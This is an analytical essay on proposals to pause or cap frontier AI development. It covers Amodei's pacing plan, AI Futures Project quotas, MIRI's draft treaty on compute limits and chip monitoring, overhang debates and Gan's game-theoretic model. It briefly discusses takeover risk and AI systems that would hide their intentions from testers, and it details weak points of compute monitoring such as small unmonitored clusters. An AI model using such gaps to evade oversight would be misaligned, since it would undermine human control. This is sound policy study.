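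Amodei took up the phrase in September and proposed a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified.

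In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) distinguishes pacing AI development from a pause, and calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, leaving the other two reasons. Thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or would notice in time if it could not.

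Amodei's proposals include short and conditional pauses. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Amodei gives no values for these thresholds and would have a qualified agency set them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, which it describes as an experiment and may lengthen.

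The most detailed plan for a government pause comes from a forecasting group, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It offers four options, which the US government could mostly adopt in order:

- The government temporarily stops all improvement of frontier models, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
- Companies must use at least, say, 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable.
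- As an alternative to those quotas, companies may use only older models, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier, to help with AI research.
- Independent assessors estimate each company's future risk, and the company must stay below a maximum.

Several of these rules avoid questions that a regulator could not easily answer. Safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes AI more capable, so the project would have companies publish most of the code and results from their safety quota. A company that used the quota to make its models more capable would then pay for work that all its competitors could copy.

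The project calls the full stop in the first option a stopgap, to last until the government has set up rules under which training can resume. This is an unusual condition for ending a pause. A government can tell whether it has auditors and working quotas, but it may never know whether AI is safe.

The fourth option is the project's ideal, though it might still tolerate a lot of danger. In the project's example, a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and the rule reduces this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three leading companies, a risk of roughly 1% a month from each adds up to 40% in about 17 months. The project calls this threshold enormously high. It also warns that companies would press the assessors for lenient estimates, and that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

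The project's members agree on pacing aggressively once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Waiting until then is risky because by the time people agree that companies have reached that point, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones.

### Lasting too long or ending too soon

A pause that its supporters meant to be short could become indefinite. A government might write an open-ended ban into law, or extend a temporary one, as Germany did with a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011. Or it might leave AI development legal but require approvals that nobody can obtain.

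Critics of pausing expect pauses to be extended by default because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. The systems people fear most would hide their intentions even under close examination, so passing a test would not prove them safe. If the law demands proof, developers could wait for decades. Chips would accumulate in the meantime, and governments might put off a restart for fear of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The pause could also gain supporters who want to keep it for other reasons, such as protecting jobs.

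The critics also argue that such a pause would be hard to maintain. Any country that broke it might become immensely rich, and governments have not managed to get rid of tax havens, which offer a much smaller reward. As after a pivotal act, the searches would become more intrusive over time, until perhaps only a world government with police powers everywhere could enforce the ban. People would also go without the medicines and wealth that AI might have brought. A society that lived this way for centuries might come to prefer it and never build advanced AI.

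Advocates reply that people and governments would give up the pause long before they accepted a global police state. They add that a pause need not last forever to provide most of its benefit. Some would also ban research into better chips and algorithms to keep training expensive. Such a ban looks feasible for chips, which require large factories, but much less so for algorithms, which a small team can improve with modest equipment.

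Another reply is that a pause could end in stages. Experts could judge certain kinds of AI safe for certain uses and release those while the rest stayed restricted. People would then lose less by waiting, although someone would still have to decide which systems qualify.

The critics' argument is strong against a pause that ends only on proof of safety or on scientific consensus. It is much weaker against one that expires unless a legislature votes to renew it, since supporters would have to persuade the legislature again each time.

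A pause can also end before it has achieved its purpose. The AI Futures Project warns that domestic rules last only for a limited time and that a government may change its mind. A new president can often reverse a predecessor's policy. Donald Trump was sceptical when Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

Foreign competition also limits how long a pause can last. The project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms. If Chinese dominance then seemed imminent, the US could speed up again, so such a pause in effect has two exit conditions and ends when either is met. If making AI safe takes three years and the lead lasts one, the pause ends before the safety condition is met. The project estimates that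 an international agreement could gain years or even decades, so it prefers one and has written a separate proposal, Plan A, to bring one about.

Anthropic's promises show how competition can weaken a commitment to pause. The company pledged to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In June it offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept". Its delay in November did not depend on its rivals, but Anthropic could end it whenever it chose.

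### The four questions applied to a pause

A pause gives people time to work on the cause of the danger but does not itself remove that cause. If the pause ends on a set date, nobody has to check whether they did the work. A test can show that a developer has fixed one known fault in one model. The 2025 statement sets the most demanding conditions, requiring both evidence that people can control a superintelligence and public consent to building one.

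When only some developers stop, they have a strong motive to resume because they lose revenue and their lead shrinks. Their competitors have good reason to keep working. A pause that binds everyone reduces the fear of falling behind, but it also increases what a developer would gain by cheating first. Companies also have an interest in declaring their own safety work finished.

The capacity to develop AI usually grows during a pause. Even under the AI Futures Project's complete stop, engineers could make models cheaper to run, and companies could prepare training data for later use. Factories would also keep making chips unless another rule stopped them.

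Pauses differ most in who has the authority to end them. Each company that paused in 2026 acted as judge in its own case, which was Kant's complaint about states. An auditor or regulator who applied published criteria would be a clear improvement, especially if developers could appeal. But permission to train the next model does not settle who will control a superintelligence or whether people in other countries have any say. If a pause ends before governments have agreed on how to decide those questions, the dispute over them will resume when training does.

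## Compute caps and the regime that keeps them

A government that orders AI developers to stop has to define what it is forbidding. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before it exists, but computing work is easier to count. Inspectors can check whether developers comply with a compute cap, whether it limits FLOP or chips, without judging whether a model is safe.

MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, wants a compute cap as part of a plan called "Off Switch and Halt". MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research describes the off switch as the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects and checking that none are running anywhere. Governments could build it before they agree on whether to use it. The halt is a long moratorium on frontier development. An AI disaster might persuade governments to begin with a short pause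 while they prepare the moratorium, but MIRI warns that there may be no such disaster before a much worse one. MIRI considers the alternatives, including a US race to superintelligence, unacceptably dangerous.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the halt as a fifteen-article treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The four MIRI researchers who drafted it call its numbers guesses and admit that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

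### What the draft treaty forbids

The draft sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data for review before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission.

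A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that predate the treaty. Without it, a company could keep improving a powerful older model.

The treaty also limits chips, which it counts in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in less than three hours.

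Companies already train models with more compute than the cap allows. By mid-2025, they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. They could keep running these models for customers, and the coalition's technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. The cap is low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it is sensible to brake early.

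### Finding the chips and watching them

Inspectors can't enforce the cap unless they know where the chips are. Under the draft's timetable, governments would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters covered by the rule would take until the second year, although Article V allows only 120 days for all of them.

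Large sites are hard to hide. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible in satellite images. Inspectors might visit aluminium smelters in case someone had secretly turned one into a data centre. For smaller clusters, governments would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily anyone could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and think finding one may become quite difficult below 100. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Detection would be even harder if a government hid its own chips, because the police searching for them would work for that government.

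New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Scher guesses that about three factories produce nearly all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy the chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join. China's growing chip industry would need the same monitoring.

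Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). During a large training run, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while chips that only answer users' questions communicate much less. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between groups of chips, which would make large training runs very inefficient but leave inference possible. They could also rerun a sample of the work an owner had declared and check whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

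Some of this technology is immature. Scher acknowledges that slow connections might stop working as a limit if developers got better at spreading training over distant sites. Chips that could securely report how they are used, even if a government tried to tamper with them, are probably two to five years away.

The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to run. An owner with a model good enough at AI research could use permitted inference to invent better training methods, so inspectors would have to monitor what the model was working on. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft in 2025, did not think existing models were clearly capable of this. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if governments let AI advance much further before signing.

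### How better methods wear down a cap

A FLOP cap limits the computation used to train a model, but as researchers find better methods, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study of language models which estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A cap that stays at 10^24 FLOP therefore permits more capable models every year. If methods become *m* times more efficient each year, after *t* years a training run at the cap matches a run *m*^*t* times larger using the original methods.

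| Yearly improvement | Years since the cap began | A run at the cap does the work of one | Time for 16 H100s to match an original run at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 | 27 times larger | 27 days |
| 3-fold | 5 | 243 times larger | 3 days |
| 6-fold | 3 | 216 times larger | 3.4 days |
| 6-fold | 5 | 7,776 times larger | about 2 hours |

At the start, the same 16 chips would need two years. After three years of threefold annual improvement, someone whose site isn't inspected could do in a month what was considered impractical when the treaty was written.

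The coalition could lower the cap to compensate, but not for long. To keep its original effect, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years at the 3-fold rate, or in about two and a half years at the 6-fold rate. A run of that size takes a week on 16 chips, so the limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink too, and eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible, and think it would be wrong even if it were.

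These rates are very uncertain. The 3-fold rate is a historical average, and the 6-fold rate illustrates how much the choice matters. Doubling the yearly rate multiplies the five-year result by 32. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the 2024 study, the transformer design used in today's language models alone reduced the computing work 7.2-fold, nearly two years of average progress. Some methods help more at one scale than at another, so an average drawn from many models may not hold for runs at the cap. The average also comes from years in which companies were free to spend on research. If a treaty capped their training runs and nothing else, they might spend even more on better methods, since that would be the only legal way to improve their models.

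A cap therefore needs a second rule that slows research. If such a rule reduced the improvement to 20% a year, then after five years a run at the cap would do only as much as a run about 2.5 times larger could have done at the start.

### Restricting research

Article VIII of the draft bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans research on methods for training across scattered, unmonitored sites and on the design of better AI chips. Nobody may fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal.

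Each country would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, few enough to make this at least conceivable. They also point to a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it. In his talk, Scher called a ban on AI research "only a little crazy", but said verifying it looked hard and was one of the plan's weak points.

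Scher returned to this weakness in June 2026 in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which lists 28 ways to check whether a country is complying. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to detect secret projects. Governments could offer informants asylum and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects.

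For known organisations, he prefers automated checks. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, so inspectors wouldn't see the company's trade secrets. Inspectors would also check that training runs on monitored chips used no unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might make a discovery on a few hidden chips, but would risk exposure if it tried to use it in a large monitored data centre.

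Many people would also stop because the work had become a crime. Scher expects total effort on frontier research to fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, an estimate he calls speculative.

Scher's most damaging concession concerns small experiments. He cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight. The ban would still obstruct some of this work, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, which are easier to detect.

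Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. They become harder to deal with once AI systems can do research themselves, because a hidden project then needs chips but hardly any human experts, and so has fewer people who might inform on it. He expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. He also warns that governments could misuse his mechanisms for political repression, and he is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban.

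The ban would probably work much better against public research than against a determined state. It would end the open exchange of methods through papers and conferences, where small groups learn much of what they know. That could slow the erosion of the cap considerably, but the coalition would still have to lower it from time to time.

### Punishing and stopping violators

A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty must first ask for an explanation. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If this doesn't resolve the matter, the coalition's Executive Council can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions.

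Article XII goes further and authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence may take them against another member or a country that never joined. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions. It must also publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory. The other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

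The attacking state doesn't need the Council's permission, and the Council reviews the attack only afterwards. Otherwise the treaty could hardly restrain its two most powerful members. The US and China are the Council's only initial members, and it decides by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own suspicious site or a finding that it had broken the rules. The draft compensates by giving both countries all the technical body's information and letting each run its own verification. But if they disagree about a violation, each has to decide alone whether to attack the other. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate after losing its data centres, and deterring it from breaking out gets harder as its stock of chips grows.

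### Who can change or end the halt

The US and China may later admit other countries to the Executive Council. Until then, everyone else can suggest amendments, join some discussions by invitation and attend a review conference every three years. An amendment takes effect when the Council's members agree on it.

A Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can dismiss, runs the technical body and proposes changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, the Director-General can change them immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

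Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as a protection against pressure to relax the rules. But it makes tightening them equally hard, which is awkward for a limit that weakens by itself as methods improve. If better methods tripled what a run at the cap could achieve, either power could refuse to lower the cap permanently, and the old limit would remain in place.

The draft treaty lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months, the country must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. In effect, a country can leave the treaty but cannot resume frontier development. Scher and colleagues admit that this is hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and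 continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips.

The treaty has no end date, and none of its fifteen articles contains an exit condition. The accompanying text says only what the conditions "may include":

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
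- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. An appendix describes a possible sequence in which the world first solves these problems and then builds superintelligence safely, but it doesn't specify who would decide when the problems have been solved.

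By default, the US and Chinese governments would decide when the halt ends. They could end it by amending the treaty or raising the cap, or they could let the technical body approve one very large project as an exception. They wouldn't need the agreement of any scientific panel or other country. Either could also keep the halt in place indefinitely by withholding consent. Scher and colleagues think the halt may need to last decades.

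### What the halt would cost

The draft acknowledges that people would lose some of the benefits of more advanced AI, and that the US would give up its technological lead. Inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse their new powers to track researchers and monitor data centres.

They answer the worry about authoritarian government by arguing that the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. MIRI adds that central control is most dangerous if one country has already gained a decisive advantage, and much less so if many countries build the off switch together. This argument is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is fifty years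 away would be accepting surveillance now for protection against a distant danger.

Scher argues that winning the race would bring the United States no advantage, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owners along with everyone else. A government that trusted its engineers to control the system would still see the American lead as worth keeping. Scher and colleagues believe that even a 10% chance of extinction should change that government's mind.

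Critics who share much of MIRI's concern object to the research ban. They argue that, besides time, alignment research benefits from money, talented people, computing power and capable models to experiment on, all of which a ban would reduce. They would rather keep working with the strongest models that researchers can study at minimal risk. They accept that the world might need to halt for decades, but don't think this is certain.

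Defenders of the draft reply that safety researchers could ask the international body for more computing power if they were stuck without it. They also expect that by the time any treaty took effect, developers would already have reached the limit of what was safe. The draft provides a legal route for such requests by letting the technical body exempt safety evaluations from the cap. But the US or China could veto any exemption, and might do so if it suspected the other would learn how to build stronger models.

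Others worry that the draft is too lenient because it leaves the chips intact. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, so other countries would have plenty of time to react. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they are optimistic about monitoring. They concede that the draft also relies on dangerous AI continuing to need large training runs. Some recent models gain much of their ability by computing more when they answer a question, which a cap on training does not limit.

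### The four questions applied to a compute cap

The draft has a clearly stronger claim to authority than a pivotal act or a company's own pause. It has written procedures for complaints, inspections, amendments and withdrawal, and its members would have signed it, though it would also bind countries that refused to join. Its weakest points are that two governments can each veto a judgment against themselves, and that nobody has agreed on how to tell when the regime should end.

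A government's motive to resume development depends on what it believes. It gains nothing by cheating if it is convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, but if it thinks it could control a superintelligence, it gains more from cheating when its rivals comply. Fear of rivals can also lead governments to resume. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that a rival's secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Good verification reduces that fear, so doubts about the research ban also weaken the motive to keep the cap.

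The capacity to resume starts high because the data centres remain, and it grows as methods improve. The Council may limit how many AI chips factories produce each year, but the draft does not require it to. Without such a limit, a country could legally stockpile monitored chips for years and then expel the inspectors.

The treaty leaves the cause of the danger in place. It gives researchers time to learn how to align a superintelligence, but no article obliges any government to pay for that work. Even if they succeeded, the question of who should control one would remain, and the treaty has no procedure for deciding it.

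## Why a halt becomes harder to defend as compute grows

MIRI's draft treaty would stop large training runs but let factories go on making chips. AI systems would get no stronger while it held, but the added chips would let every member build stronger ones faster. If the halt ended, progress might resume with a sudden jump in capabilities. Long before that, a country that secretly broke the halt would need less time to pull ahead, so its rivals would have less time to stop it.

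### Overhang

Overhang is unused capacity, in chips or known methods, that builds up during a halt and allows a sudden jump in AI capability when the halt ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which reviews a 2023 debate about pausing AI, gives the standard explanation. AI improves because researchers find better methods and because computers get faster and cheaper. A pause might slow the research slightly, but hardware would keep improving. When the pause ended, companies would rush to train models on the improved hardware. Engineers would lose the gradual progress that lets them find faults in fairly simple systems before they build powerful ones.

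*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, suggests measuring overhang by how many times larger a training run could be if the rules allowed it. If a regulator raises a compute cap in steps, training runs grow gradually, but if a treaty collapses, they can jump in size all at once. The AI Futures Project calls idle chips "dry tinder" for this reason, and expects more of them to build up under an international agreement than under domestic rules.

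The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much a delay adds. Suppose a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and it uses half of it to make AI more capable. After a one-year pause it has four times as much compute, so it can repeat its old schedule with an eighth of the total, which frees three-eighths for safety research. If it instead keeps using half for capabilities, it advances about twice as fast as before. Growing compute can support safety work, but somebody has to make the laboratory use it that way.

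Researchers can keep finding new methods even under a strict cap because, as Scher concedes, many discoveries take only a handful of chips. But the experiments are getting bigger. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), if the trend continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, the level above which MIRI's draft forbids training. A cap might then slow research.

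There is little evidence from other technologies that pauses lead to jumps in progress. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023) reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds no good example of this. The closest is the land speed record, which rose little between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War had drawn industry away from racing cars, but it also produced the jet engine. Once private buyers could get jet engines, the record rose very fast for two years, without quite reaching its old trend, and then stalled again.

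The post offers several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled staff leave a field that might stay banned. AI companies are also among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a ban on their work would slow chip progress too. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) makes a similar case, and adds that a jump would happen only if a pause held back one input while everything else continued at full speed. A commenter on that post disagreed, arguing that if Nvidia released three generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power as before.

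Readers of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggested the naval treaties between the world wars as an example. Under the treaties, the powers built few battleships while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly. The researcher replied that the available figures for naval tonnage were too unreliable to test the idea, and that countries build more warships when they expect to fight. The history therefore gives some reason to doubt that progress would leap ahead after an orderly pause. It is much weaker evidence about a treaty that collapses because rivals have resumed racing, since they would quickly restore funding and staff.

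### A frozen gap and a shrinking window

Growing compute can undermine a halt even if nobody ever lifts it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a single-author working paper, Gan (2026) asks how long two rival countries could keep up a voluntary pause. The paper's numbers are illustrative inputs, not estimates of what any country can do or wants.

In the model, one country leads another by six months, and both agree to pause. The danger is a breakout, in which one of them resumes the forbidden work, usually in secret. The other then has a limited response window, the time from the start of the breakout until responding no longer helps. Gan assumes that the leader's window closes when the follower catches up.

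The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader's models and methods, which Gan calls diffusion. In each month, diffusion closes 10.6% of whatever gap remains. If its own research moved at a constant speed, the time it needed to catch a leader that had stopped would be

catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*,

where *G* is the gap, *δ* the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and *a* the speed of the follower's own research. Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn, and its own research has to do the rest. A follower that owes about 80% of its initial progress to diffusion therefore takes about 12 months to make up a six-month lead. Gan chose the inputs to match the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up.

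During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so a secret programme that starts a year into the pause does its own research at twice the speed. The capability gap is unchanged, but after one year the follower needs only 8.61 months to close it, and after two years only 5.74.

In Powell's account of the commitment problem, one state grows stronger and its rival can see it. In a pause of this kind, what shifts is the ability to break the agreement quickly, and an observer who watched only the two countries' best models would see no change.

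### How much monitoring the pause needs

Gan puts this window into a game with two choices. Each country can pause or advance, and its payoff also depends on what the other does:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting while the rival advances) |
| Country advances | 3.2 (unanswered breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

To get these payoffs, he gives survival a value of 1 and full control over AI a value of 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while one that advances alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. He admits that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

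Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1.0. Monitoring changes this because, if one country breaks the halt, the other has a chance to restart its own programme in time, which would leave both with 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because 1.0 is better than the 0.6 that country would get by waiting.

Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce about a breakout, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that a breakout goes undetected for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). A country that breaks out gets 1.0 if the rival catches it, and 2.2 more if not. It will comply only if

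2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*), which means *m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*.

The shorter the window, the more monitoring deterrence takes. But monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will join an agreement that leaves it worse off than a race. Their consent therefore requires

2.5 − 27*m* ≥ 1.0, which means *m* ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.0556.

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The leader's window for answering a breakout by the follower starts well above that and falls below it after a year and a half:

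| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date on which the countries could support the agreement. At month 24, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than it could get by racing. Even before month 18.9, the agreement is possible but not guaranteed, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

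Deterrence in this sense is also much weaker than it sounds. At the minimum level of monitoring, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make a breakout not worth the gamble, but a country that tried one would still succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains by cooperating. A government that feared one successful breakout above all else would not find the minimum level reassuring.

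### What moves the date

Gan varies the inputs to see how long the agreement could last in other circumstances:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
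| The follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheater would run out of time before the scheduled restart, so halving the cost of monitoring sustains the agreement almost to the end. Gan assumes this cost stays constant, but it might rise. In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten reviewed, Nora Belrose argued that a pause gets harder to enforce as training hardware becomes cheaper and smaller.

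The agreement doesn't last as long when the rivals are nearly equal. A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes, so it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months, which would make possible an agreement that otherwise could never have started.

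If the two countries have equal capability as well, a breakout immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement can then work only if a small lead is harmless and the cheat needs a larger one to do anything decisive. Even if a lead must reach six months to be decisive, that is still too short for an agreement to work. These cases matter because export controls, smuggling and new factories can change how much compute a follower has, perhaps during the pause.

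The leader might cheat too. Gan fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months, although the leader's chips would also be multiplying. If the leader's breakout becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as it would in the first 12 months at full speed, the last date moves forward to month 12.4.

The countries can make the agreement last longer by adding safety research to it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the chance of catastrophe falls by about a third if the follower matches the leader's safety research. He applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperation to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to break out and willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit remains if monitoring costs up to 27% more, which leaves some room to pay for checking the safety research, though inspectors may struggle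 to tell it from work that makes AI more capable.

The leader can also slow diffusion by protecting its secrets. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would pause development for five years. That is far longer than the basic example allows, so the plan would need several of these improvements at once.

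### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

The risks in the game are much lower than those in the scenario it comes from, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and cooperation through a 36-month pause has a 2.3% chance. As the race becomes more dangerous, agreement at first becomes impossible, rather than easier as one might expect.

A halt becomes harder to defend because the threat to restart the race stops being credible. At a risk of 80%, a race is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 to each country. Waiting while the rival advances is worth at least 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 = 0, provided that one country advancing alone is no more dangerous than two. A country that discovered its rival breaking out would therefore keep waiting. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring will deter it.

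Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. After 6.1 months, restarting becomes the better choice, which makes the threat to restart credible. Before then, the countries would need some other reason to comply. The threat can support the agreement only until month 10.4, probably because the same research also reduces what each country would lose by racing, while the window keeps shrinking.

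Gan also tries a milder scenario, in which a race carries a 28% risk. The threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little more than racing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The window shrinks in every version, but whether it lasts two years, four months or no time at all depends on risks that nobody can measure.

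The benefit of a pause also depends on what happens after the first country finishes its AI programme. In the more dangerous scenario, a 24-month mutual pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if that country somehow makes the other's AI harmless. If the second country also finishes its programme, the pause reduces the chance only from 99% to 79%.

### What the result assumes

The window shrinks in this model because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the countries agree. He lists this as a limitation of the paper, since a pause could change how much companies invest. The sceptics about overhang have a strong point here, because the window shrinks more slowly if investors lose interest and chip companies lose their best customers. Under his formula for equal rivals, the last date would move from month 12.4 to about month 22 if compute doubled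 every year instead of every six months.

If compute stopped growing, the window would stay at 12 months and the agreement would not expire for this reason. A limit on chip production, which MIRI's draft permits but doesn't require, would therefore make a halt much more stable. Better methods could still shorten the window if researchers kept finding them in secret.

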